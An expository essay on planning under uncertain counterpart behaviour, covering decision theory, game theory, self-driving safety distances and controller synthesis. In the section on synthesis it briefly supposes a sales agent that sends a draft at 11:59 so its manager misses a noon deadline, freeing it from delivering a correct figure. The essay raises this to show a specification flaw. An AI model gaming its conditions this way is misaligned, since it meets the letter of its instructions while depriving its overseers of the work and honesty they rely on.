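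Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a decision-maker's preferences follow this rule for some u and C exactly when they satisfy a short list of axioms. Most of these are standard, such as the requirement that preferences rank all options consistently, but two matter most. *Certainty-independence* means that mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. *Uncertainty aversion* means that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. In the second urn, a person who tosses a coin to decide which colour to back wins half the time whatever the urn holds, so the mixture is worth $50 although each bet is worth only $40. The coin protects the person here in the same way as it does with the two-armed bandit.

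The theorem assumes uncertainty aversion, so it is a weaker argument for caution than it may appear. A designer can use it to work out what follows from wanting to hedge when probabilities are unknown, but not to show that an agent ought to want this.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* offers a more modest defence by separating two standards. Choosing one option over another is "objectively rational" only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. When that standard doesn't settle the matter, an agent can still make the "subjectively rational" choice, which is given by the maxmin rule. Suppose the sales agent knows only that the customer's agent will do its share with a probability between 30 and 90 per cent. The expected value of joint work is then between €300 and €900, compared with €400 for working alone, so neither choice is objectively better.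 Under the maxmin rule, the sales agent works alone. If further evidence raised the lowest probability to 50 per cent, joint work would be better by both standards.

A restricted Nash response, used in games like poker, is a special case of the maxmin rule. The agent supposes that its opponent follows a model with probability p and otherwise might do anything. It then chooses the strategy with the best worst-case result across the behaviours this allows. A higher p narrows the range of behaviours.

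Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents, applies the idea to a world that an agent can't model completely, for instance because it contains other agents as complex as itself. Each hypothesis is a set of possible environments, so it can leave parts of the world unspecified. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* uses the name "Murphy" for whatever picks the worst environment that a hypothesis allows. The agent also gives ordinary probabilities to its hypotheses, so it doesn't expect the worst of everything. Suppose the sales agent gives 90 per cent to the hypothesis that the customer's agent does its share at least 60 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent to the hypothesis that anything could happen. Joint work is then worth 0.9 × €600 + 0.1 × €0 = €540, so the agent prefers it to working alone.

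### The cost in lost cooperation

The main objection to planning for a hostile counterpart is that it gives up the gains from cooperation, which can be large when two agents meet repeatedly. Suppose two companies' agents exchange customer records in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each agent can send its records or withhold them. If both send, each gains 3, and if both withhold, each gains 1. If only one sends, it gains nothing and the other gains 5. An agent can guarantee itself at most 10 in total, by always withholding.

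An agent could instead send its records in the first round and then copy whatever the other agent did in the previous round. The table shows its total over ten rounds against two kinds of partner.

| Agent's strategy | Partner sends first, then copies | Partner always withholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always withhold | 14 | 10 |
| Send first, then copy | 30 | 9 |

Insisting on the highest guarantee protects the agent from a loss of 1 but can leave it 16 worse off. If these are the only two kinds of partner, sending first is better whenever the chance of meeting a copier is above 1 in 17, or about 6 per cent. *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) found that most learning algorithms of the time performed poorly in some important repeated games because they could not make profitable compromises. The paper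 concluded that an agent has to balance limiting its losses against other aims.

Defenders of maxmin can reply that the guarantee is only a minimum. The infra-Bayesian introduction points out that an agent will do better than its guarantee when nobody is working against it. That is true of the sales agent if its partner turns out to be reliable, but it doesn't help much here, because an agent that always withholds gets 14 from a willing partner instead of 10 and still misses the 30.

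A better reply is that the agent can include the hypothesis that its partner is cooperative, and drop it if it proves wrong. In repeated games, many outcomes are better than the guaranteed minimum. As *Fixed points in mortal population games* explains, the folk theorem states that an equilibrium can support any combination of payoffs in which every player gets more than its minimum. In the record exchange, these include 3 per round for both agents, if the exchange has no fixed end and the agents care enough about later rounds. The article proposes to test whether infra-Bayesian agents have an advantage over ordinary Bayesian ones in such games. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* argues that infra-Bayesian agents would arrive at outcomes by a kind of haggling. Both proposals are theoretical and leave open whether agents built this way would cooperate in practice.

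The objection is strongest when the set of possibilities includes everything, the stakes in each round are small and the agent can stop after one bad result. It is much weaker for a single irreversible step. If sending the records even once would expose every customer's bank details, the agent can't treat the first round as a low-risk test, and a 6 per cent chance of a willing partner would be a poor reason to send the records.

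### Groups that collude or fail

When an agent works with several others, some of them may collude. The BAR model treats colluding members as Byzantine, which quickly uses up its allowance for faulty members. Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, count colluding and faulty players separately. A set of strategies is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to k players can make any of its members better off by changing strategy together. It is *t-immune* if no group of up to t players can make the others worse off, whatever it does. A *(k, t)-robust* equilibrium withstands both kinds of player at once. A Nash equilibrium covers only the case k = 1 and t = 0, in which a single player deviates for its own benefit.

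Halpern uses agents at a bargaining table to show that a plan can withstand self-interested agents and still fail after a single fault. If everyone stays, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get nothing. Nobody gains by leaving, alone or in a group, so staying is k-resilient for every k. But it isn't even 1-immune, because if one agent crashes or leaves for no good reason, all the others get nothing.

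Abraham and colleagues also calculated how many players a group needs to replace a trusted mediator, someone who collects everyone's private information and tells each player what to do. If the plan is (k, t)-robust with a mediator, more than 3k + 3t players can carry it out without one by exchanging messages with each other. With no colluders, the minimum is 3t + 1 players, the same as for Byzantine faults. A group needs seven players to tolerate one self-interested player and one faulty one, and ten to tolerate two colluders and one faulty player.

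The message exchange works without knowledge of the players' utilities, which the BAR model needs, but the original plan may be robust only for some utilities. Smaller groups can sometimes manage too, under extra conditions such as known utilities and a way to punish deviation. For a team of AI agents, the hard part is choosing k. If five of seven agents run on the same language model, a designer has little reason to assume that at most one or two of them would join the same deviation.

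### When strategy itself costs something

The discussion so far has left out the computation needed to work out a strategy. In *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass have each player choose a program, and the player's payoff depends on both the outcome and the computing resources the program uses. This resembles Russell and Subramanian's idea of judging programs by their results, except that the other players are also choosing programs.

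In one of their examples, a player can either say whether a large number is prime, with a reward if right and a penalty if wrong, or decline and take a small guaranteed payment. The player should always work out the answer if doing so takes no time or effort, but should decline if it takes too much. An agent may likewise do better working alone than analysing how a counterpart would respond to each possible offer.

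The cost of running a program can also remove the equilibrium a designer was counting on. In rock-paper-scissors, the usual equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. But suppose it costs more to run a program that randomises than one that always plays the same move. Against a random opponent every move does equally well, so a player can save money by always playing rock. The opponent should then always play paper, which makes scissors the best reply, and so on without end. An agent that has to draw ten contracts out of 40 can randomise the draw cheaply, but preparing to check any of the 40 may be expensive.

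In the record exchange, cooperation can be easier to sustain when computation reduces an agent's payoff. If both agents know that round ten is the last, neither has a reason to send its records then, since the other can't respond afterwards. Neither then has a reason to send them in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. But an agent has to keep track of the round to act on this reasoning. Suppose the exchange has 50 rounds and each counts 10 per cent less than the one before. Withholding in the last round then gains an agent only about 0.01, measured in first-round payoffs. If keeping count reduces its payoff by more than that, it does better to go on copying its partner. Halpern and Pass show that two such agents can cooperate to the end in equilibrium.

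## Setting a reasonable worst case for human behaviour: the example of driving

Two agents that exchange records for 50 rounds can learn what to expect of each other. A robot crossing a busy room, or a car on a motorway, meets most people only once, for a few seconds, so its designer has to decide beforehand what to assume strangers will do. Engineers working on driverless cars have put numbers on some of these assumptions. Earlier work on slower robots had shown the effects of expecting too little of people.

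### The freezing robot

Trautman and Krause (2010) described the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. A robot predicts where each person in a crowd will walk, then looks for a path that avoids them all. In a dense enough crowd it finds every path unsafe, so it stops or makes a long detour, although a person could walk through.

Predicting people's movements more accurately isn't enough to solve this problem, as Trautman (2013) showed in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. If several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, even a perfect forecast of the paths they would take without the robot there contains no gap, although they would open one as it approached. On the scale from hostile to friendly, a robot using this forecast treats people as indifferent when most of them are mildly friendly.

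Assuming that everyone will step aside is no better. Trautman and Patel warn in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory* that a robot built on this assumption acts as if it can control the crowd, which makes it aggressive and possibly dangerous. Both mistakes have happened on public roads. In 2016 a Google car hit a bus after its software predicted that the bus would give way, and in 2025 Waymo cars came to a halt in the street.

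Trautman's planner treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. Let f_R be the robot's path, f_1 to f_n the paths of the people, and z everything the robot has observed. The planner gives each combination of paths the probability

p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z) = (1/Z) · ψ(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) · p(f_R | z) · p(f_1 | z) · … · p(f_n | z)

Here p(f_1 | z) is the probability that the first person would take a given path if nobody were in the way. The function ψ is small when any two paths come too close together, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, follows its own path from that combination, and plans again about ten times a second. To keep up that pace, it considers only the five people it is most likely to hit.

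The non-cooperative planner that Trautman used for comparison assumes each person will take their most probable path and searches only over the robot's own paths. The cooperative planner is closer to Littman's rule for friends because it chooses everyone's actions together, but its plans can't easily depend on a person doing something improbable.

Trautman first compared the planners on ten scenes from a video of a crowd at a doorway in Zurich. Each planner had the same starting point and destination as a real pedestrian. The table gives averages in pixels, and 13 pixels is roughly the width of a person's shoulders.

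| | Path length | Closest approach to anyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real pedestrian | 378 | 21 |
| Cooperative planner | 370 | 23 |
| Non-cooperative planner | 403 | 28 |

The non-cooperative planner took a longer path than the cooperative one in all ten scenes. On average it also seems to have kept further from people, but this result depends on two scenes in which it stayed at least 65 pixels from everybody. In the other eight, it came slightly closer than the cooperative planner, at 18 pixels against 20. The test was somewhat artificial because the people in the video couldn't react to the robot and had already made room for the pedestrian it replaced.

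A live trial followed in a student cafeteria, where a robot with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second had to cross six metres of floor. Trautman walked behind it and stopped it if a collision looked imminent, and any run stopped this way counted as unsafe. The non-cooperative planner was unsafe in 63 per cent of 126 runs and the cooperative one in 19 per cent of 108. The non-cooperative planner often crept along the walls to avoid the crowd, and the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to do this safely. At the highest densities, with people almost shoulder to shoulder, both planners usually failed.

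Most of the improvement came from expecting people to make room. Trautman and Patel report that a simpler cooperative planner, which had no model of where people were heading, was unsafe in 28 per cent of 89 runs. The non-cooperative planner was unsafe more than twice as often, even though it had such a model. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the person judging whether a collision was imminent had also designed the cooperative planner, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

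### Why a car can't allow for everything

Cars face the same problem at higher speeds. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) consider a car in the middle lane of a motorway, surrounded by other cars. If the other cars might do anything, the middle car cannot guarantee that they won't hit it. This situation arises on any road with more than two lanes, so a car programmed to avoid it would have to stay parked.

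Proving safety through test driving isn't practical either. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye thought society would demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. Showing this statistically would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and a change to the planning software would mean repeating the test.

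They proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, or RSS, which is based on the legal duty of care. The law expects people to take reasonable care when they might harm others, and drivers meet this duty by making reasonable assumptions about how badly others will behave. RSS has five rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
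- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

RSS turns these rules into formulas by limiting what behaviour the car must plan for from other road users. The car plans for all of them to do the worst those limits allow at the same time. Unlike a deviation budget, RSS allows any number of deviations but limits how severe each one can be.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also wanted the rules to be useful, meaning that a car following them shouldn't hold up traffic. If a car changed lanes only when the gap was so large that nobody else needed to adjust, it would be careful, but in most places it would wait so long that it blocked the road.

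### The safe following distance

The formula for the first rule covers two cars in one lane. The rear car is travelling at speed v_r and the front car at v_f when the front car suddenly brakes. Four more quantities determine how much room the rear car needs:

- ρ is its response time, the delay before it starts to brake.
- a is the most it might accelerate during that delay.
- b_own is the least braking it will then apply.
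- b_lead is the hardest braking it assumes of the car in front.

The smallest safe distance between the cars is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_own) − v_f² / (2·b_lead)

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

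Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s² for 1 second before it responds, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car is assumed to brake at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 21 metres before it responds and 60.5 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

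The formula compares only the places where the cars stop, which is enough if the front car brakes harder than the rear one. Once the front car is slower, it stays slower until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest at either the start or the end.

If the gap falls below d, the rear car has to brake at b_own or harder after its response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this will never hit the car in front, provided that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_lead. They also chose the rules so that a car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and then apply the strictest. Planning therefore takes less computation, because the car doesn't have to consider every combination of what its neighbours might do.

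### What caution costs in road space

The rear car can't know how hard the front car can brake, so someone has to choose a value for b_lead. The table shows the effect of that choice, with everything else as in the example. The last column assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the safe distance.

| Hardest braking assumed of the car in front | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
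| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 m/s² | 48.2 m | 1,350 |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | 1,080 |
| No limit (it may stop dead) | 81.5 m | 830 |

If cars follow at a distance that assumes the car in front can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, each car needs 5 more metres of road and the capacity of the lane falls by about 7.5 per cent. If they assume no limit on how hard the car in front can brake, capacity falls by 29 per cent.

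A designer can also make cautious assumptions more practical by improving the car. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives sample values that match the example except for a response time of 0.3 seconds, which reduces the safe distance to 34.1 metres. If the car in front might stop dead, the car that responds faster needs 59.1 metres, hardly more than the slower-responding car needs when the braking of the car in front is assumed not to exceed 8 m/s². Similarly, a sales agent that can find another approver within an hour doesn't need to assume as much about when the manager will reply.

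### A standard without numbers

The main standard for such assumptions is IEEE 2846, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a minimum set of assumptions that developers must consider when they build safety models for automated driving (IEEE, 2022). The 2022 edition is still active. A 2025 amendment adds lane changes and more types of road user. According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), it was then on sale as an approved draft. A companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024, covers how to choose values.

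The standard asks developers to allow for behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which an overview from IEEE defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of several common situations, the standard lists the aspects of behaviour for which a safety model must set a limit. When a car follows another road user, the list contains only how hard that road user brakes. When a pedestrian crosses the road, it includes walking speed, how quickly the pedestrian can turn, and response time.

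The standard gives these limits as symbols, without values. For example, it requires a developer to assume some maximum braking rate for the car in front but doesn't set the rate. IEEE quotes two rules that do contain numbers. A German rule lets an automated car assume that vehicles ahead will brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations rule for lane-keeping systems treats braking by the car itself above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. In January 2022, these were the only such assumptions in regulation.

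The scope statement on the IEEE working group's web page (*WG*) excludes errors in perception and prediction. A car could therefore use every limit correctly and still crash because it misjudged a gap by ten metres.

### Taking limits from traffic data

One way to set the numbers is to measure how people drive. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, used almost three hours of drone video from a German university campus with a speed limit of 50 km/h, showing 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A program treated each car in turn as the automated one, found the moments that matched four situations from the standard, and recorded how nearby road users moved. Each upper limit was the largest value recorded.

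| Road user ahead of the car | Cases | Hardest braking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car or other vehicle | 328 | 2.01 m/s² |
| Cyclist | 132 | 2.46 m/s² |
| Motorcyclist | 17 | 1.94 m/s² |
| Pedestrian | 3 | 0.95 m/s² |

Certad and colleagues warn that the three pedestrian cases may not be representative. The vehicle figure comes from far more cases, but it is only a quarter of the 8 m/s² in the example, presumably because nobody on the campus had to brake in an emergency while the drone was filming.

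If a designer nevertheless used 2.01 m/s² as b_lead in the motorway example, the formula would wrongly give a safe distance of zero, because it only works when the front car brakes harder than the rear one. Calculating the two cars' positions second by second gives a safe distance of 6.1 metres. If the rear car kept that distance and the front car braked at 8 m/s², the rear car would hit it at a relative speed of about 10 metres per second, almost as soon as the rear car began to brake.

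A limit taken from campus streets was not meant for motorways, but it can be too low even for the same streets. If the drone had filmed for another three hours in similar conditions, it would have had an even chance of recording a vehicle braking harder than 2.01 m/s², because the hardest braking in the six hours is as likely to fall in one half as in the other. The sales agent would make the same mistake if it treated the manager's slowest reply so far as the slowest possible.

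Using the largest recorded value as the worst case can also be too strict. Among 1,464 cases of pedestrians crossing the road, Certad and colleagues found a top speed of 8.24 metres per second, which is a sprint. In studies that IEEE collected, average speeds at crossings were between 1.5 and 1.9 metres per second, but one entry for running jaywalkers reaches 12.4, about as fast as anyone has ever run. A pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, 3 metres from a car's path, would reach the path in 1.7 seconds at 1.8 metres per second, but in a quarter of a second at 12.4. A car that allowed for the higher speed at every parked van would have to drive very slowly through most towns.

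A designer could instead weigh the harm that a stricter limit prevents against the road space and time it uses. That requires knowing how often people brake harder or run faster than each possible limit. Three hours of video provides little evidence about events that happen once in a thousand hours, but these rare events matter most for safety.

Simulators let researchers test more driving at less cost. Certad and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Rodionova and others that tried different RSS values in a driving simulator and found that assertive driving could be the most useful while staying within the safety limits. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had argued that a simulator can be accurate for one way of driving and wrong for another. If a car starts following more closely, the drivers around it may react in ways the simulator doesn't include.

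### When other drivers break the limits

Hasuo explains that the RSS proof assumes other vehicles also act responsibly, and in return requires the car to behave in a way others can rely on. He considers it unrealistic to expect an end to accidents, because other vehicles, especially those with human drivers, may not follow the rules.

In the motorway example, suppose the rear car assumes the front car will brake at no more than 6 m/s² and so follows at 48.2 metres, but the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car brakes at only 4 m/s², as planned, it will hit the stopped car at about 8 metres per second.

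Weast (2020), who worked at Intel, defends RSS on this point in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, arguing that the fifth rule covers behaviour outside the limits because the car must still avoid the accident if it can. In this case, the car can stop in time by braking at 4.7 m/s² instead of 4, which is still below the 5 m/s² threshold for an emergency under the United Nations rule.

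The reply works in this case because b_own, which Hasuo describes as the hardest *comfortable* braking, leaves the car able to brake harder if it has to. A designer who set b_own to the car's physical maximum would get a shorter following distance but would leave the car few ways to follow the fifth rule. The rule also doesn't guarantee that an escape exists, and the car in the middle lane may have none.

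Hasuo sees another benefit in that the rules help establish who is liable. A car that kept to them isn't responsible for a collision, and a manufacturer can know this before it sells the car. This helps courts and insurers, but it doesn't protect a passenger from a driver who breaks the rules. RSS does require more than staying within one's legal rights. In Weast's example, a car has a green light while another driver is running the red. Traffic law lets the first car go, but under the third rule it has to yield.

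### Who chooses the limits

Weast argues for having limits at all mainly because a car guaranteed never to hit the one in front would have to assume that every vehicle brakes like a race car. It would then leave very long gaps, worsen traffic flow and annoy other drivers. The formula supports this, but the argument rules out only the extreme assumption and doesn't help to choose between 8 and 10 m/s², where the stricter assumption lengthens the gap by 5 metres.

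Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought regulators should make that choice, because the limits determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about others. So far, companies have had more influence. IEEE lists eight voting members in the group responsible for the standard, all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Regulators occasionally attend as observers. Because the standard contains no numbers, each developer picks its own wherever the law doesn't specify any.

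Companies have reasons to be careful, since they may have to pay for a crash and can lose the public's trust. But a car that follows closely and rarely hesitates is easier to sell, and some of the added risk falls on people outside it. Weast replies that the limits can be adjusted to what each society expects, because a safe distance in Germany may differ from one in Italy. He also stresses that the model is open, so a regulator that finds 8 m/s² too lenient can require 10 without a redesign of the car.

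## Deciding what the plan does when an assumption fails

When another driver exceeds the limits a car planned for, the fifth rule of RSS requires the car to avoid the accident if it can. Many plans contain no such rule. An agent's *fallback* is what it does once it finds that an assumption about a counterpart has failed. Much of the theory about choosing a fallback comes from *reactive synthesis*, the automatic construction of controllers.

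In reactive synthesis, a designer writes down the assumptions about the environment (everything the controller doesn't control) and the guarantees that the controller must meet. A synthesis program then either builds a controller that meets the guarantees in every environment that satisfies the assumptions, or reports that none exists. The result covers every sequence of events that the assumptions allow, which testing cannot do.

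### Keeping a promise by breaking its condition

The standard rule for such a controller is "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold". In logic, a statement of this form is true whenever its first half is false, so a controller that can make an assumption fail can satisfy the rule without delivering the guarantees. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this flaw with a coach who promises the team's owners a win, provided no player gets injured. The coach can keep this promise without winning by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

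Their software example is a controller that receives requests and issues grants. The designer assumes that requests will never stop permanently, and that after each request the environment will wait for a grant before sending another. The guarantee is that the controller grants every request at the next step. A controller that never grants anything satisfies this specification. After its first request, the environment can either wait forever, so that requests stop, or send another request too early. Either way it breaks an assumption, and the guarantee no longer applies.

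A sales agent could exploit the same gap. Suppose its instructions are to deliver a correct figure if the manager approves the draft by noon. It could send her the draft at 11:59, so that she probably misses the deadline and it no longer has to deliver a correct figure.

One widely used form of synthesis partly closes the gap by requiring the controller to keep its step-by-step guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its step-by-step assumptions. This rules out the controller that never grants, because it breaks its guarantee before the environment breaks an assumption. But if the designer asks for a grant "eventually" instead of at the next step, that controller is allowed again, because there is no particular step at which the grant is overdue.

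### The 101st plane

Bloem and colleagues propose four aims for a controller. They illustrate two of them with an airport whose control system assumes that at most 100 planes will arrive at once. The example, in which a 101st plane arrives, can be extended to the other two aims.

"Be correct" means meeting the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold. Standard synthesis achieves this, but it allows a controller designed for at most 100 planes to stop serving any planes when a 101st arrives.

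"Don't be lazy" means meeting the guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions fail. The airport could make the last plane wait, or respond to every plane a little more slowly. Robust synthesis is a method that counts the steps at which the environment breaks its assumptions and the steps at which the controller breaks its guarantees, then keeps the second number as small as possible relative to the first. A brief excess of planes should then cause only a brief delay. But existing versions consider only the worst case, so two controllers with the same worst case count as equally good, even if one copes much better on an ordinary busy day.

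"Never give up" applies when the controller can't be certain of meeting its guarantees but might still meet them. The airport, for example, may be able to land far more than 100 planes on time unless they all declare an emergency together, which is very unlikely. In one method, the controller works out in advance which sequences of events could force a failure, watches for them, and alerts a human operator a set number of steps before the failure could happen. At the airport, it would call for help as emergencies mounted, rather than as soon as a 101st plane appeared. This works only if a qualified person is available and has time to act.

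"Cooperate" means helping the environment to keep the assumptions, or at least not forcing it to break them. An airport that delayed landings until 101 planes were circling would violate this aim. *Assume-guarantee* synthesis builds two components together so that both meet their specifications. If one is replaced by any version that meets the same specification, the other still meets its own. For example, if a neighbouring airport promises to send no more than 100 planes at once, and this one promises to land them on time, either airport can change its software without consulting the other, provided the new software keeps that airport's promise.

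Such a pair of components doesn't always exist. Suppose this airport must also land a plane every two minutes, but the neighbour has promised only to keep sending planes. The two could agree on a timetable that satisfies both, but no controller at this airport can meet its requirement with every neighbour that keeps its promise.

Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches and found none that met all four aims.

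### Recovering between failures

A deviation budget limits the number of failures in a whole run. In *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults* (2012), Huang, Schewe and colleagues proposed a limit that restarts after each recovery. A system is *k-resilient* if it can repeatedly survive up to k failures and recover, without end, as long as each recovery gets a short period without failures.

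Their example is a 20-hour flight on which a component fails every ten hours on average and takes 36 seconds to repair. If the aircraft can tolerate three failures in total, it has a 14.3 per cent chance of having more. If it can tolerate only one failure at a time, the chance of a second failure before the first is repaired is 0.2 per cent, because 36 seconds is a thousandth of ten hours. If it can tolerate three at a time, the chance of exceeding that limit is about two in a billion.

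Huang and colleagues find the k-resilient states of a system by setting up a game between the controller and an opponent who causes failures. They start with every state in which the system hasn't broken down. They then remove any state from which the controller can't stay within the set when nothing fails, or can't return to it after up to k failures. This leaves fewer states to return to, so they repeat the test until it removes no more.

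The difference is also large in the earlier example of 20 independent tool calls that each fail 5 per cent of the time, where a budget of one failure was enough in 73.6 per cent of runs. If the agent recovers fully from a failure whenever the next call works, it copes in 95.6 per cent of runs, because only two failures in a row defeat it. Recovering this way doesn't help the agent meet a deadline, because every recovery takes time. It also helps much less when failures share a cause, such as a bad network, and so come in clusters.

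Later researchers applied the idea to broken assumptions as well as broken components. *Specifiable robustness in reactive synthesis* (2022) lets the designer state which violations the system should tolerate, such as misreading its inputs for up to k steps in a row, and how it should recover.

### Assumptions an agent cannot break

Another response to the coach problem is to restrict what counts as an assumption. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) accepts only assumptions that the environment can satisfy whatever the agent does. The assumptions in the request example fail this test, because the environment can't both wait for a grant and keep sending requests if the controller never issues one.

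The assumption "the manager approves the draft by noon" also fails the test, because the agent could make it false by never sending the draft. "The manager replies within two hours of receiving a draft" passes. With assumptions like the second, the agent can't cause the failure and then use it as an excuse.

Aminof and colleagues also prove that, if an assumption passes the test, a strategy certain to reach the goal exists exactly when one exists for the bare "if" rule. Designers who want a guaranteed strategy can therefore keep using tools built for that rule. But the test doesn't determine what the agent should do if the manager fails to reply, and sometimes no guaranteed strategy exists.

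### Best-effort strategies

De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, describe a robot that must build an arch from blocks that a person nearby can also move. The person can always take the arch apart, so standard synthesis reports that the task is impossible and returns no plan. But most people wouldn't do that, so the robot should start building.

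One strategy *dominates* another if it reaches the goal against every environment behaviour that the other does, and *strictly* dominates it if it also succeeds against at least one more. A *best-effort* strategy is one that no other strategy strictly dominates. Doing nothing isn't best-effort for the robot, because it never produces an arch, while building produces one whenever the person leaves the blocks alone.

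In *Best-Effort Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin sort the situations an agent can reach into three classes. In a winning situation, the agent can guarantee that it reaches the goal, and a best-effort strategy does so. In a pending situation, success depends on the environment, and the strategy keeps at least one route to the goal open. In a losing situation, the goal can't be reached, so the strategy may take any permitted action.

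A best-effort strategy always exists. If there were only finitely many strategies, one could find it by starting with any strategy and repeatedly switching to one that strictly dominates it. Each switch adds behaviours the agent can succeed against and gives none up, so no strategy can recur and the switching must end at a best-effort strategy. With infinitely many strategies, the switching might never end, so the proof instead works through the possible histories from shortest to longest and chooses the best available continuation at each, preferring winning to pending and pending to losing. Later choices never worsen an earlier result, so no other strategy can strictly dominate the one this produces.

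Finding a best-effort strategy is no harder in the worst case than finding a guaranteed one. Both can take time that grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the specification. The algorithm builds one map of the possible situations and solves three games on it, to find where the agent can force its goal, where the environment can still keep the assumption, and where the two could reach the goal together. The agent then forces the goal where it can, and elsewhere follows a strategy that could reach the goal if the environment cooperates. Solving the second and third games adds little to the time needed to build the map and solve the first.

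The extra computation also seems small in practice. De Giacomo and colleagues measured only a small overhead in planning problems. Another of their papers, *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023), compared three versions of the algorithm, and the best outperformed leading tools that look only for guaranteed strategies.

The bare "if" rule was good enough for finding guaranteed strategies, but it misleads an agent that can only do its best. Aminof and colleagues show this with the Star Wars droid C-3PO, who has to load boxes at a space port until his friends rescue him. He assumes that the port will dismantle him if he stops while boxes are waiting. Under the bare rule, loading nothing counts as a best effort, even though it gets him dismantled in any port that behaves as he assumes. This is because a port that spared an idle droid would break his assumption, and the rule counts a broken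 assumption as success.

### One goal or several

An agent can also work with two models of its environment, one for expected behaviour and a broader one that includes exceptional behaviour such as faults. In *Synthesizing Strategies under Expected and Exceptional Environment Behaviors*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues describe a robot that needs to reach the roof. Its battery lasts 20 time steps, and it can recharge inside either of two lifts. The main lift normally arrives within 5 steps. The service lift is 11 steps away and could come at any time. In the exceptional model, one of the lifts may be broken.

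If the robot waits at the main lift until its battery dies, it is certain to succeed in normal conditions but will fail if that lift is broken. If it goes straight to the service lift, it gives up the guarantee of success in normal conditions. It does better to wait between 5 and 8 steps and then walk to the service lift. This guarantees success in normal conditions and is also a best effort in exceptional ones. After 9 steps it would be too late to leave, because the battery would run out as the robot arrived.

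Aminof and colleagues prove that the two requirements never conflict. If any strategy guarantees the goal in expected conditions, then some strategy guarantees it and is also a best effort in exceptional conditions. But the theory doesn't determine how long the robot should wait. Most people would leave after 5 steps to have more time at the service lift. Leaving after 8 is equally a best effort, because the models contain no probabilities and the service lift might come late.

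The robot has the same goal in both models. When conditions are bad enough, an agent may need a different one, since a best-effort strategy offers no guidance once its only goal is out of reach. Ciolek, D'Ippolito and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior (Extended Version)*, give each model its own goal. Their example is a robot in a corridor that can walk or run:

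| What the robot assumes | Its goal |
| --- | --- |
| Every movement works and does no damage | Reach the far end undamaged |
| Every movement works but may scratch the robot | Reach the far end |
| Walking may fail, and running may break the robot | Return to base for servicing |

The robot starts with the most optimistic model. When it observes something the current model can't explain, it moves down to the most optimistic model that can, and pursues that model's goal. If it gets scratched, it stops trying to arrive undamaged but still heads for the far end. If it tries to move and stays where it is, it turns back.

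The plan must also let the robot reach the new goal from any point where it might have to switch. The robot therefore never runs, even while it uses the most optimistic model, because a broken robot can't achieve any of the three goals. This makes every trip slower, even when nothing goes wrong. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely running is to break the robot and how much the delay matters, but the method doesn't factor in either.

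The robot in this scheme only moves down. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) ranks goals from easy to demanding and lets the agent move up again. At every point, the agent secures the most demanding goal it can guarantee and keeps harder ones open in case the environment's behaviour makes them achievable. The computation grows only with the square of the number of goals.

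### Failures that trigger no fallback

All these fallbacks depend on the agent noticing the deviation. Huang and colleagues assume that fault detection is reliable, and the robot in the corridor changes its model only when an observation doesn't fit. If the robot is already scratched, it can't notice a new scratch. Similarly, a truncated table returned with a success code doesn't contradict the optimistic model, so it doesn't trigger a fallback.

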